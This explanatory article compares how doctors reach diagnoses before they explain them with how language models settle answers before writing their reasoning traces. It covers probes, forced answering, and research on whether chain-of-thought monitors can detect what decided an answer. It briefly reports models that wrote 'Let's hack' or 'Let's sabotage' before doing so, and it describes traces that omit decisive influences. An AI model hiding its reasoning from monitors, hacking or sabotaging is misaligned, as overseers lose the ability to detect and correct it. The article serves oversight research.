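# Answer-first reasoning in medical experts and AI models, and how to oversee models through their reasoning traces

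## What answer-first reasoning is and why it matters to readers of reasoning traces

In answer-first reasoning, the answer forms before the reasons given for it. Medical researchers have studied it for decades in experienced doctors, who often recognize a disease within moments and work out the justification afterward. More recently, AI researchers have found something similar in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Many of these models write out their reasoning at length before they answer, and the companies that build them check it for signs of error or misconduct. How much they can learn from it depends partly on whether the answer came from that reasoning or was already set.

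### A dermatologist and a quiz question

Dermatologists speak of "blick" diagnosis, from the German word for a glance. A patient takes off his shirt, and the dermatologist sees a dark patch on his back and thinks it is melanoma. When a student asks how she knew, she points out that the patch is lopsided, has a ragged edge and several colors, and is wider than six millimeters. Those are the four items of the ABCD rule (asymmetry, border, color, diameter), a standard teaching aid for spotting this cancer, so her explanation sounds as if she had reached the diagnosis by checking them one by one.

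In *Teaching and Learning in Dermatology* (2012), Rees, a professor of dermatology at Edinburgh, argues that an expert already has the diagnosis when she starts to describe a patch of skin. She probably reports its uneven color because she has recognized the condition, rather than recognizing the condition by its color. Experts can give a convincing account of how they reached a diagnosis, and probably feel obliged to when teaching, but the account may be wrong even when the diagnosis is right.

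Response times fit this account but don't prove it. In *Improvement in Medical Expertise Independent of Stable Knowledge*, Norman, Brooks and colleagues (1988) showed six dermatologists 100 slides of common skin conditions and asked for a diagnosis as fast as possible. The dermatologists got about 85% right. Their correct answers took 7.7 seconds on average, and their wrong answers took 17.5. In *Diagnostic accuracy and metacognition in dermatology* (Helm, Baroz and colleagues, 2026), board-certified dermatologists chose among three diagnoses for each photograph. Accuracy was 80% for the quickest answers and 50% for the slowest. Seven seconds is long enough to go through a four-item checklist, so speed alone does not rule one out, and the slow answers were presumably for harder pictures. Still, the right answers seldom seem to have needed much deliberation.

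The AI example comes from *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers gave DeepSeek-R1, an openly available model, a multiple-choice question about the meaning of the term "New World Order". Before the model had written any reasoning, a probe (a small classifier trained to predict the model's final answer from its internal state) put more than 90% probability on option B, which was correct. The probe's estimate then stayed the same while the model wrote that it needed to "recall the term" and went through all four options three times.

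Boppana and colleagues call such text performative. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater*, a summary from the company where most of the team works, adds that the word doesn't imply deception. Training rewards reasoning that leads to correct answers, so the text has to be useful to the model but need not keep a reader up to date.

The same model behaved differently on a question about Python. It leaned toward option B, which would have been right in an older version of the language, and the probability the probe gave to B rose to 90% as the model went through the choices. At the 38th step, the model began to discuss what had changed in Python 3. Its written answer and the probe's estimate then switched to another option at about the same time. A model evidently uses answer-first reasoning on some questions and not on others.

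### How a language model writes, and what fits in one pass

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. To choose the next token, the model converts the text so far into long lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which transforms the output of the layer below. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations. They contain, in some form, whatever the model has computed about the text at that point, so a probe can extract information from them. The top layer produces a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the whole stack again. Each run is called a forward pass, and Anthropic (2025) puts the work at billions of computations per word.

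A model can do a good deal of reasoning in a single pass, without writing out the steps. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* describes an experiment at Anthropic in which researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model produced "Austin", and the researchers found an intermediate step, Texas, inside the model that it had not written down. When they replaced the activation patterns for Texas with those for California, the model produced "Sacramento". So the model had worked out the state first and then its capital. A quiz question that mainly tests recall requires little more than this, and the model can have its answer by the time it has finished reading the question.

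A long calculation is different. Suppose a model has to start from 17 and carry out sixty operations, each on the result of the one before. The model can do an enormous amount of work in parallel, but that doesn't help here, because each operation has to wait for the previous one and the model has a limited number of layers.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) put a number on this limit in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They break the network's computation between one readable token and the next into elementary operations on one or two numbers, then find the longest chain in which each operation needs the result of the one before. They call the length of that chain the opaque serial depth. For Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's open models, it is at most 11,322 + 20 · log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens in the text. This bound is 11,662 at the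 greatest length the model accepts, and doubling the text adds only 20. The number of reasoning steps that fit must be much lower, because the figure is an upper bound and a single multiplication or addition is far smaller than a step of reasoning.

A model can get around this limit by writing out intermediate results. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, describe the written text as a form of working memory. While choosing a token, the model can look back at the activations it computed for earlier ones, but information moves only upward through the layers, so the top layers' results can return to the bottom only as a written token. In the sixty-operation task, the model writes down the eighth result, reads it back in and starts on the ninth with all its layers available again. For tasks with enough sequential steps, Korbak and colleagues conclude that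 some of the reasoning, but not necessarily all, has to pass through the text. They also concede that a model might in principle use words in a private sense that no reader could decode, though they think its training on human writing makes that unlikely by default.

### Traces, monitors and faithfulness

A model's reasoning trace, also called its chain of thought, is the text it writes while working toward an answer. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) describes how recent reasoning models put the trace between special tags, before the final answer. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning, and in the simplest form of this training, the reward depends only on the final answer. Training then shapes the trace only by favoring text that helps the model reach high-scoring answers.

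A monitor is a person or program that reads a model's trace and output to detect error or misconduct. It is often a second language model.

Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace reflects the process that produced the answer. Nobody can establish it by reading the trace alone, because it is a relation between the trace and that process. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses "post-hoc reasoning" for cases where the answer is in place before the trace begins. The result is a post-hoc justification, meaning reasons that a person or model produces after settling on the answer, whether or not they are good reasons. The term is not a criticism, though it sounds like one in ordinary speech. Even a proof, which is as good as reasons get, is a post-hoc justification if the mathematician saw that the theorem must be true before proving it.

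### Four questions that readers run together

Someone who calls a trace unfaithful, or a doctor's explanation a rationalization, may have any of four complaints in mind:

- timing: the answer formed before the reasoning began;
- dependence: the reasoning did not help to produce the answer;
- soundness: the reasons are bad ones;
- disclosure: the text conceals the order in which things happened.

Each is a separate question of fact, and an answer to one usually leaves the others open.

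Whether reasons are sound doesn't depend on whether the answer came first. The dermatologist recognized the melanoma before she listed any features, but the patch is lopsided and ragged, and those features do count toward melanoma. The student can check this with a ruler and a textbook without knowing the order of her thoughts. If the edge had been smooth and she had called it ragged anyway, her reasons would have been worthless, even with the same timing. Likewise, DeepSeek-R1's three passes through the four options might be accurate history or full of mistakes, and the probe's early reading doesn't show which. Cox and colleagues split soundness into two checks, whether the stated premises are true and whether the conclusion follows from them, and an argument can fail either one alone.

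Soundness is also the only one of the four that a reader can largely judge from the page, which may be why readers so often use it to judge the other three, though it is a poor substitute for them. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), which looks at grade-school mathematics, makes the related point that if correct answers frequently come with invalid traces, readers cannot treat a trace as straightforward evidence of how the model reasoned.

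What an explanation discloses about how the answer was reached can change while everything else stays the same. Suppose the dermatologist had told the student that she knew the diagnosis at first sight and that the signs she then listed support it. The student would have understood that the list was a check on a diagnosis she had already made. DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, wrote that it had to recall the term, which presented the answer as still to be found. If the trace had opened by naming B as nearly certain and then gone through the alternatives, a monitor reading only the text would have learned what the probe detected. The Python trace did disclose its turning point, because the text changed when the model's internal state did.

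Timing and dependence are the hardest pair to separate, and they are only partly independent. If an answer is in place early and nothing in the trace could change it, the answer does not depend on the trace. But an early answer may still be open to revision. Cox and colleagues tested this on small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, using questions the models had originally answered correctly. When they replaced the written reasoning with an ellipsis, the answer changed in at most 20% of cases for 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, so the models mostly did not need their reasoning. When they replaced it with reasoning that contained a planted mistake, the models often followed the mistake. On a task that asks whether a sentence about history contains an anachronism, more than half of the answers flipped in every model, although written reasoning had improved accuracy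 least on this task.

The flat probe reading suggests that the model's review of the options contributed nothing to its choice of B, but it does not show what would have happened if the review had turned up a serious objection. The dermatologist's list might also have mattered, because she might have looked again if she had gone to point out the ragged edge and found a smooth one.

A trace that reaches its answer late may still not disclose what influenced that answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) selected cases where a model without a trace had less than a 1% chance of giving the right answer, so it could hardly have had the answer before reasoning. They then compared how often the model reached the right answer with and without a particular attribute of the patient. On a difficult medical-diagnosis task, the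 patient's sex influenced at least 19% of these correct answers, but this influence was almost never disclosed in the traces. A patient's sex can be good evidence for a diagnosis, but it is worrying that a reader could not have learned from the traces that it played a part.

Bürger and colleagues explain how this can happen with a similar example. A model may need to write out the conversion of laboratory values into familiar units, but factor in the patient's age in a single pass without writing it down. The trace is then necessary for the answer but leaves out one of the things that decided it.

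### What overseers lose when a trace is a justification

Overseers read traces because the alternative is mostly numbers, and because reading them has proved useful. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" before doing so. If a trace records how the model reached its answer, a monitor can find where the reasoning went wrong, judge how unsure the model was and see what decided the answer. A post-hoc justification doesn't reliably support any of this. Correcting a mistake in the trace may fix nothing, because that mistake may not have caused the answer. Three rounds of weighing options look like doubt, even though the probe detected hardly any. The consideration that decided the answer may also be missing, which is the most serious problem for anyone looking for misconduct, because a harmless-looking trace is then weak evidence that the model is harmless.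 *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes traces that lack the relevant information from traces that are hard to understand and from monitors that misread a clear text. It treats the lack of information as especially acute, because a trace that adds nothing to the prompt cannot help any monitor. It also notes that recent frontier models can do more without written reasoning than their predecessors could, so they may settle more questions before writing out any reasoning, as with the one about the New World Order.

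## How experienced doctors reach a diagnosis before they explain it

A dermatologist can often diagnose from a single look. Most other doctors have to work from a conversation in which the facts come out one at a time over several minutes. Even so, they usually have the diagnosis in mind near the beginning, at least as a candidate, and spend much of the remaining time testing it.

### The search for a reasoning skill

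In the early 1970s, research groups at Michigan State University and McMaster University tried to identify the reasoning skill that sets good diagnosticians apart, so that medical schools could teach it. Norman (2005), who belonged to the McMaster group, recounts this history in *Research in clinical reasoning*. Both groups watched experienced doctors and students interview standardized patients, people playing a patient with a particular illness. At Michigan State, Elstein, Shulman and Sprafka had the doctors think aloud. At McMaster, Barrows and his colleagues filmed the interviews, played them back and asked the doctors what they had been thinking.

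The Michigan State group published its results as a book in 1978, and Barrows and colleagues followed with a paper in 1982. Both groups found that within a few minutes, a doctor had several possible diagnoses in mind and was collecting facts to rule them in or out. Researchers call this the hypothetico-deductive method. Students used it too, so it did not explain the experts' skill. The experts had better hypotheses than the students, though they did not have more of them or think of them sooner. The accuracy of these early hypotheses strongly predicted the final conclusion.

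Both methods rely on doctors' own accounts of their thinking, which Rees's argument gives some reason to distrust. Still, a doctor who says "pneumonia" in the second minute of an interview has thought of pneumonia by then, even if she later gives the wrong explanation for why she thought of it.

A doctor's success on one case also poorly predicted success on another. The correlation between two cases was typically 0.1 to 0.3, and even at 0.3, results on one case account for only 9% of the variation in results on the other. Elstein called this content specificity. Success mostly didn't carry over from chest pain to joint pain, as would be expected if it came from a general talent for reasoning, so researchers began to study what doctors know about particular diseases and how they retrieve it from memory.

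### From a cue to a short list

Suppose a 64-year-old woman who had a hip replaced ten days ago comes to an emergency department because she is suddenly short of breath. Many doctors will think of a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot lodged in the arteries of the lung) before she finishes her second sentence.

On one widely held account, experienced doctors reach a diagnosis by matching the patient to an illness script. *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* (Schmidt and Mamede, 2020) defines these scripts as mental scenarios that cover the conditions in which a disease arises, the disease process and its consequences, including signs, symptoms and management. A script for pulmonary embolism might start with recent surgery or a long spell in bed. A clot then forms in a leg vein, breaks loose and travels to the lung, and the patient becomes breathless, with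 a fast pulse and sharp pain when breathing in.

The script links the disease to things a doctor can observe. When a patient shows a few of them, they activate the script, and the doctor has a hypothesis. She can then check for the other findings in the script, so she asks about pain in the calf and takes the pulse. If she finds a high fever and a cough with green phlegm instead, those findings may activate the script for pneumonia, which she tests in the same way. *How Expert Clinicians Intuitively Recognize a Medical Diagnosis* (Brush, Sherbino and Norman, 2017) describes a similar process, in which experts list hypotheses by intuition and then test each one analytically.

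Doctors also seem to recognize new patients by their resemblance to old ones. Psychologists had found something similar in chess. A master who sees a mid-game position for five seconds can typically recall where about 80% of the pieces stood, and by one estimate has some 50,000 positions in memory. When researchers tried similar tests in medicine, experienced doctors did not reliably recall more about a case than less experienced ones. Norman argues that this is because every piece on a chessboard matters, whereas a doctor gains little from remembering everything about a patient. He thinks doctors instead remember a large collection of past cases and retrieve a similar one quickly and without noticing, much as anyone recognizes a chair.

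Mechanisms, scripts and remembered patients probably coexist. According to a theory that Norman helped develop, doctors acquire them in that order, starting with the biology they learn in their first years of medical school. Experts rarely use this biology on ordinary cases, just as someone who has memorized 14 × 14 doesn't need to multiply. But they can still go back to it, and on very difficult kidney cases, specialists used far more basic science than novices did and were much more successful.

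Recognition can produce several candidate diagnoses at once, even when it takes only moments. Scientific American's *Doctors diagnose in a jiffy and using common regions of the brain* describes a brain-imaging study in which doctors named mostly familiar conditions in medical images. This used the same set of brain areas as naming animals or letters, but placed heavier demands on two areas that serve higher cognitive processing. Many of the doctors recalled considering more than one name before they answered.

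### Why the explanation can run the other way

Explanations that doctors give after the fact have misled researchers as well as students. In the 1980s, Patel and Groen reported that experts reason forward from the findings to the diagnosis, for example from crushing chest pain that spreads down the left arm to a probable heart attack. Novices seemed to reason backward, starting from a guess and looking for findings that would fit it. As Norman recounts, Eva and colleagues later objected that some of the evidence came from questioning the doctors afterward. Someone who already knows the answer can easily arrange the findings to lead to it. Forward reasoning may therefore result from a correct diagnosis rather than produce it.

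An experiment by Norman, Brooks and colleagues (1999) supports the objection. They taught novices to read electrocardiograms (ECGs), the tracings of the heart's electrical activity. Novices who listed a tracing's features before making a diagnosis (the forward group) got 41.9% right, while those who worked backward from a possible diagnosis got 61.3%. The comparison was not quite fair, because the researchers took the tracing away from the forward group after it had listed the features. In a second experiment, they let the forward group keep the tracing, and it scored 49.4%, against 61.9% for the backward group. Having a possible diagnosis in mind apparently helped these novices find the relevant features, although an expectation can also lead doctors to report features that aren't there.

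### How early the hypotheses come

Gruppen, Woolliscroft and Wolf found in 1988 that primary care physicians had the correct diagnosis in 78% of cases from the chief complaint (the patient's stated reason for coming) alone. Common conditions make up much of primary care, so the figure is probably lower elsewhere.

Emergency physicians see a less predictable mix of cases. For *How and when do expert emergency physicians generate and evaluate diagnostic hypotheses* (2014), researchers filmed emergencies with a camera mounted on the physician's head, then interviewed the physicians as they watched the recording. The physicians thought of five diagnoses on average. About 25% came before they met the patient, presumably from the triage note or the ambulance crew, and 75% came in the first five minutes with the patient. The physicians then ranked the hypotheses, usually without conscious effort.

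These physicians had the likely answers within minutes, but they did not regard any hypothesis as fully confirmed or refuted until the test results were back. They seem to have kept the alternatives open on purpose, knowing that they could be wrong. Doctors also rely on more than their own memory. UMich Nursing's *Video Ethnography Plus Stimulated Recall* (2025), a podcast about a more recent study with head-mounted cameras, reports that emergency doctors' decisions depend heavily on their team, tools and surroundings.

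Doctors can form a first impression of an image in a fraction of a second. Monteiro, Sherbino and colleagues (2024), in *The influence of viewing time on visual diagnostic accuracy*, showed physicians chest X-rays and ECGs for between 175 and 1,000 milliseconds and asked only whether each was normal or abnormal. The physicians detected 78% of the abnormal X-rays and 67% of the abnormal ECGs. Detection rates are informative only alongside false-alarm rates, because a physician who called every image abnormal would detect 100% of the abnormal ones. In a second experiment with longer viewing times, senior physicians wrongly flagged 10% of normal ECGs, while residents (qualified doctors still training in a specialty) flagged 27%. Pelaccia, Sherbino and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic reasoning and cognitive error in emergency medicine*, report that overall accuracy was about 70% to 83% for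 the very short exposures and rose only slightly as the exposure lengthened.

Expert radiologists have the same ability with more specialized images. According to Raat (2021), they can tell abnormal mammograms, prostate images and cervical cell samples from normal ones at better than chance after a brief glimpse, typically of 250 to 500 milliseconds. A radiologist can sense from a glimpse that something is wrong without knowing what it is or where. Patients need much greater accuracy than this, and *Mandating Limits on Workload, Duty, and Speed in Radiology* (2022) points out that subtle abnormalities take longer to find.

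### How a similar case helps or misleads

If doctors recognize diseases partly by recalling earlier patients, a single earlier patient should affect a later diagnosis. *Role of Specific Similarity in a Medical Diagnostic Task* (Brooks, Norman and Allen, 1991) tested this in three experiments with residents and general practitioners. The doctors saw a set of skin disease cases and later diagnosed new ones. They diagnosed a new case more accurately when it looked like one they had already seen.

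The earlier case helped the doctors more with cases that resembled it than with cases of the same disease that looked different, so the resemblance itself must have mattered, not just the reminder that the disease exists. The doctors also chose from a list that always contained the right answer, so nobody failed because they couldn't recall the disease's name. The effect was still there after two weeks. It was also about as strong when the doctors argued for alternative diagnoses before choosing as when they gave a quick first impression, which suggests that deliberating does not eliminate it.

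The effect can be large. Norman cites accuracy gains of about 40% for residents in dermatology and 28% to 44% for medical students. *The Non-Analytical Basis of Clinical Reasoning* estimates that resemblance to a specific earlier case accounts for about 30% of diagnosis in dermatology.

The same process can also mislead doctors. In a 1999 experiment by Hatala, Norman and Brooks, residents practiced on ECGs that came with a few details about each patient. Half saw a particular kind of heart attack in a 55-year-old banker, and half saw it in an 80-year-old woman. Later, all of them saw an ECG from a 55-year-old banker with a different problem, an electrical fault in the heart called left bundle branch block. Residents who had seen the woman's ECG were right 46% of the time, and those who had seen the first banker's were right 23% of the time. A patient's job has no bearing on how to read an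 ECG, and Norman takes the result as a sign that the residents could not inspect the process that misled them.

Psychologists call this availability bias, the tendency to rely on whatever examples come to mind most easily. The residents recalled the wrong case, but recalling a similar patient is also how doctors get many diagnoses right. That may be why experts still make mistakes on apparently easy cases. In *The Development of Expertise in Dermatology* (Norman, Rosenthal and colleagues, 1989), accuracy rose from 21% among medical students to 87% among dermatologists, but typical examples of a disease made up the same share of errors at all the higher levels of expertise. *The Non-Analytical Basis of Clinical Reasoning* puts that share at about 40%. Two in every five slides in the 1989 set were typical, so a textbook appearance seems to have done little to prevent errors. Dermatologists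 also predicted only 11% to 60% of their colleagues' errors, as one would expect if each doctor's mistakes came from memories of her own past patients.

### Are fast diagnoses worse?

Many medical teachers think so, and they draw on dual-process theory, which divides thinking into two kinds. System 1 is fast, automatic and largely unconscious, and it recognizes patterns. System 2 is slow, conscious and effortful, and it applies rules. In diagnosis, System 1 would supply the hypotheses and System 2 would check them. Pat Croskerry, an emergency physician, argues in *Clinical cognition and diagnostic error* (2009) that this model explains how diagnoses fail. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who made the theory famous in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), says errors of intuition occur when System 1 makes a mistake and System 2 fails to catch it. He advises people to learn to recognize the situations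 in which intuition goes wrong, and then to slow down.

Wrong diagnoses tend to be slower than right ones, the opposite of what we would expect if haste caused most errors. In the 1989 experiment, wrong answers took longer than right ones at every level of training, not only among dermatologists. Sherbino, Dore and colleagues (2012), in *The relationship between response time and diagnostic accuracy*, gave 25 written cases to 75 Canadian medical graduates who had just taken a licensing examination. The correlation between time and accuracy was −0.54, so quicker diagnoses were considerably more likely to be right.

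We can't conclude from these figures that speed is harmless, because hard cases take longer. Suppose a doctor spends 40 seconds on each of ten easy cases and solves nine. She then spends two minutes on each of ten hard cases and solves four, but would have solved only two if she had rushed. Her slow diagnoses are far less accurate than her fast ones, even though the extra time doubled the number of hard cases she solved.

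Sherbino and colleagues partly addressed this problem by analyzing each case separately. In 23 of the 25 cases, faster participants were more often right, and the relationship held after the researchers adjusted for examination scores. But the faster participants may have been better at those cases. In 19 of the 25, accuracy rose with a participant's experience of the disease, and general examination scores would only partly reflect that experience.

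Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2021), in *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, compared the time each doctor took on correct diagnoses with the time the same doctor took on incorrect ones. They recruited 117 internal medicine residents at three hospitals, two in the Netherlands and one in the United States. The residents first judged six cases that came with a suggested diagnosis, then diagnosed eight new cases. Four of the new cases resembled earlier ones but had a different correct diagnosis, which the researchers expected to induce availability bias. They found no statistically significant bias, so they compared correct diagnoses with all incorrect ones. Correct diagnoses took 115 seconds on average, and incorrect ones took 129.

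The experiment randomized only which misleading cases each resident saw, and the residents set their own pace. Comparing each resident with herself rules out the explanation that fast doctors are simply better doctors, but it means comparing different cases. Sherbino and colleagues could compare doctors on the same case, and Staal and colleagues could compare cases seen by the same doctor, but neither could control for how hard a given case was for a given doctor.

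Staal and colleagues doubt that difficulty explains the whole gap, because their residents judged their own performance poorly. Average confidence accounted for only 3% of the variation in average accuracy. But that figure compares residents with one another, and the question is whether each resident spent longer on the cases that were harder for her. Residents do seem to have had some sense of which cases those were, since they were clearly more confident in their correct diagnoses and rated the cases they got wrong as more complex.

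### What happens when researchers control the time

Experiments that change how long doctors take avoid this problem. In *The etiology of diagnostic errors*, Norman, Sherbino and colleagues (2014) gave 20 cases to second-year residents at three Canadian medical schools. They told 96 residents to be as quick as possible without making mistakes, and 108 to be careful, thorough and reflective. The careful group took 89 seconds per case, nearly 30% longer than the quick group's 69 seconds, but was only about as accurate (45.0% versus 44.5%).

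Scores that low left plenty of room for the extra time to help. But the groups were not randomized. The quick residents took part in 2010 and the careful ones in 2011, so a difference between the two years might have hidden a small benefit. Monteiro, Sherbino and Ilgen (2015), in *Disrupting diagnostic reasoning*, randomly assigned fast or slow instructions to 152 residents and 46 emergency physicians. The experienced physicians were faster and more accurate than the residents, and Pelaccia and colleagues list the experiment among those in which more time brought no improvement.

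Researchers can control exactly how long physicians look at an image. In their second experiment, Monteiro and colleagues let physicians view images for 1, 5, 10 or 20 seconds. With more time, the physicians found slightly more of the abnormalities but also raised more false alarms, and their overall accuracy hardly changed between 5 and 20 seconds.

Severe time pressure can reduce diagnostic accuracy. In 2013, 42 senior residents at three hospitals in Saudi Arabia each diagnosed eight written cases. After every case, 23 of them, chosen at random, received a message that they were behind schedule. They spent 96 seconds per case, against 152 for the others, and their average accuracy score was 0.33 against 0.51, or 37% more errors. The group with more time did better, yet Pelaccia and colleagues also cite this experiment as one in which more time did not help.

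It is less clear that the lost time itself reduced accuracy, because being told repeatedly that one is late is also stressful. In a follow-up study, *Factors underlying suboptimal diagnostic performance in physicians under time pressure*, ALQahtani, Rotgans and Mamede (2018) found that doctors under pressure reported more stress (5.80 against 4.69) and came up with fewer plausible hypotheses (0.37 against 0.51). They conclude that time pressure harms accuracy both by increasing stress and by reducing the number of plausible hypotheses. The second effect suggests that some useful hypotheses take time to form, which recognition alone would not explain.

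Reconsidering an answer can also help. *Blink or think* used keystroke records from 500 residents taking the 2010 certification examination in internal medicine. The residents changed their answers on 12% of the diagnosis questions, and a change from wrong to right was almost twice as likely as one from right to wrong. Further reflection appeared to help most on complex cases. The residents chose which answers to revisit, presumably the ones they already doubted, so the result does not support slowing down on everything.

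Together, the experiments suggest that telling doctors to take another 20 seconds has little effect, that cutting their time by a third while alarming them does harm, and that reconsidering a doubtful answer is often worthwhile.

### Faulty thinking or missing knowledge

Croskerry's side can cite reviews of real mistakes. Graber, Franklin and Gordon examined 100 diagnostic errors in 2005 and found cognitive biases in most of them, above all premature closure, or accepting a diagnosis before the decisive information is in. But these reviewers know that the diagnosis was wrong, which may influence what they find. Pelaccia and colleagues describe a test by Zwaan and colleagues, who asked physicians from a society devoted to improving diagnosis to look for biases in written cases. The physicians agreed on particular biases no more often than chance. They found twice as many biases when the last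 sentence of a case revealed that the diagnosis had been wrong.

Norman and his colleagues think doctors make mistakes mostly because they lack the right knowledge or can't retrieve it. In *Dual process models of clinical reasoning*, Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues (2024) argue that both fast and slow thinking produce errors, and that the difference between the two reflects the kind of knowledge a doctor retrieves. On this view, enough experience lets a doctor recognize a disease, and deliberating for longer may not make up for a lack of it. This fits well with the link between accuracy and experience of a particular disease, and with the Canadian trial, in which extra time didn't help. But doctors who know more about a disease may also be better at noticing when an intuition is wrong, so a correlation between knowledge and accuracy doesn't rule out Croskerry's account.

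The experiment with the two bankers shows how hard it is to separate the causes. Croskerry could call it a clear case of bias, because an irrelevant detail halved the residents' accuracy. Norman could answer that a resident who knew the tracing thoroughly would have recognized it whatever the patient's job. Even without the misleading banker, 54% of the answers were wrong, though the researchers had deliberately chosen ambiguous tracings. An experiment designed to produce a bias can show that the bias exists, but not how many errors it causes in ordinary practice.

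Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion*, reads the literature as showing that biases and gaps in knowledge contribute about equally. That is a reasonable guess, but none of the experiments above measured how much either contributes. The two causes also interact, since Staal and colleagues cite evidence that better knowledge makes doctors less prone to bias.

Their own experiment weakly supports Croskerry. In four cases, the residents gave the misleading diagnosis somewhat more often after seeing the earlier case, although the difference was not significant. These errors took 115 seconds on average, the same as correct diagnoses, while other errors took 136. Only 28 residents contributed such errors, so the difference in time between the two kinds of error could be due to chance. If the difference is real, a doctor who recalls the wrong patient is as quick as one who recalls the right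 patient, so she can't rely on hesitation to warn her of the mistake.

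## How researchers find the point at which a model settles on its answer

Researchers routinely cut a language model's reasoning trace partway through, make the model answer, and then resume the trace from the same place as if they had never asked. They can do this at any sentence, whereas a doctor made to commit to a diagnosis halfway through an interview can't be returned to her earlier state. If the model is open, researchers can also read its activations as it writes. Both techniques help them look for a settled answer, which is one already fixed inside the model that further reasoning will not normally change.

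Almost since researchers began asking models to write out their reasoning, some have suspected that it might come too late to affect the answer. Wei and colleagues at Google showed in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) that large models solved many more math word problems if they first saw a few worked examples and then wrote out their own steps. When the model gave the answer first and the steps afterward, accuracy fell to about what it had been without steps. The steps had to come before the answer to help, but this didn't show whether a model always uses steps that do come first. Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) by cutting traces short or planting a mistake in them, then checking whether the answer changed. It changed often on some tasks and hardly ever on others.

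### Ways to catch an answer early

The simplest method, forced answering, grew out of those truncation tests. Researchers take the question and the first part of the trace, add the marker that normally closes the reasoning, and write the opening words of an answer for the model to complete. On a multiple-choice question, the next token is almost certain to be A, B, C or D, so researchers can compare the probabilities of the four letters. They can repeat this after every sentence of the trace to see which answer the model would have given at each point.

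Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) concede in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* that the words added to force an answer push the model to commit when it might have kept deliberating. A model still weighing two options would then appear to have settled on one. The method is also slow, because each cut needs a new run of the model.

A probe leaves the model alone and reads the answer from its activations. The simplest kind looks at one token at a time, and on DeepSeek-R1 it failed. Boppana and colleagues found that such a probe predicted the model's final choice 32% of the time, against about 28% for chance. Information about the answer evidently doesn't sit at every token of a long trace, so they used attention probes, which learn where to look. Let h_t be the activations at token t in one chosen layer. The probe computes

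a_t = exp(q · h_t) / Σ_s exp(q · h_s)

z = Σ_t a_t W h_t

The learned list of numbers q gives each token a score, and the first line turns these scores into weights that add up to 1. The second line uses the weights to average the activations, then converts the result, through a learned table W, into one score per answer option. A last step turns those scores into probabilities. Boppana and colleagues trained the probes on trace openings of random length to predict the model's final answer, whether or not it was right. The best probe's accuracy, averaged over all positions in a trace, was 88%. An identical probe trained on shuffled answers did no better than chance, which suggests that the real probe was detecting the model's answer rather than computing its own.

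But a probe can find information that the model never uses. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied column addition in a small open model, Olmo-3 7B. Probes could detect from the activations whether a column had a 1 carried into it. Dalton then tried to flip the carry by swapping in activations from a matched problem, which should have changed only one digit of the sum. In 64 attempts with the main version of this test, the model never produced the predicted sum. The carry may be stored in a form the swap couldn't reach, or the probes may have picked up something incidental to the calculation. Cox and colleagues test whether a model uses what a probe finds by steering, which means pushing the activations in a chosen direction and checking whether the answer changes to match.

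The logit lens needs no training. Researchers take the model's final operation, which turns the top layer's activations into next-token probabilities, and apply it to a lower layer. The lens therefore detects an answer only if the answer is already in roughly the form of an upcoming word. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) checked the lens against Patchscopes, another technique for decoding activations. The two agreed on about 75% of steps, and in nearly all the rest, Patchscopes detected the answer and the lens did not.

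All three methods use something a reader of the trace doesn't have. To test what can be learned from the text alone, Boppana and colleagues gave partial traces to a monitor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked which answer the model was heading for. They told it not to solve the question itself, to treat a plain review of the options as neutral, and to reply "N/A" rather than guess too early. If the monitor solved the question anyway, it would seem to find answers that weren't in the text. It would miss hints in the text if it was too reluctant to guess.

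### Recall questions and research-level questions

Boppana and colleagues ran the probes, forced answering and the monitor on the same traces from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI. They used two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux, a cleaned-up version of a standard exam covering 57 subjects, mainly tests recall. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics that usually take several steps to answer.

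On MMLU, the probes and forced answering mostly gave the model's final answer from the beginning of the trace, while the monitor could do so only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started near chance and improved together as the trace went on. The researchers divided each trace into 5% segments and compared how fast the probe's accuracy and the monitor's accuracy rose. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference between the two rates was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. A difference near zero means that each new segment improved the monitor's accuracy about as much as the probe's.

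These are differences between slopes, so they don't measure how far the monitor was behind the probe. The probe was still somewhat ahead on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast was weaker in GPT-OSS, at 0.435 against 0.227, so its traces on hard questions still lagged noticeably.

The researchers trained the probes on MMLU and used them on GPQA-Diamond without retraining, so the probes may have missed early answers there and made the reasoning look more genuine than it was. But forced answering involves no training, and for DeepSeek-R1 it gave almost the same result (0.505 and 0.010). The monitor's caution is a stronger objection, because many traces begin by going through the options and the monitor's instructions make it wait until that review is over. A less cautious monitor might have narrowed the gap on MMLU, though the same instructions left almost no gap in slope on GPQA-Diamond.

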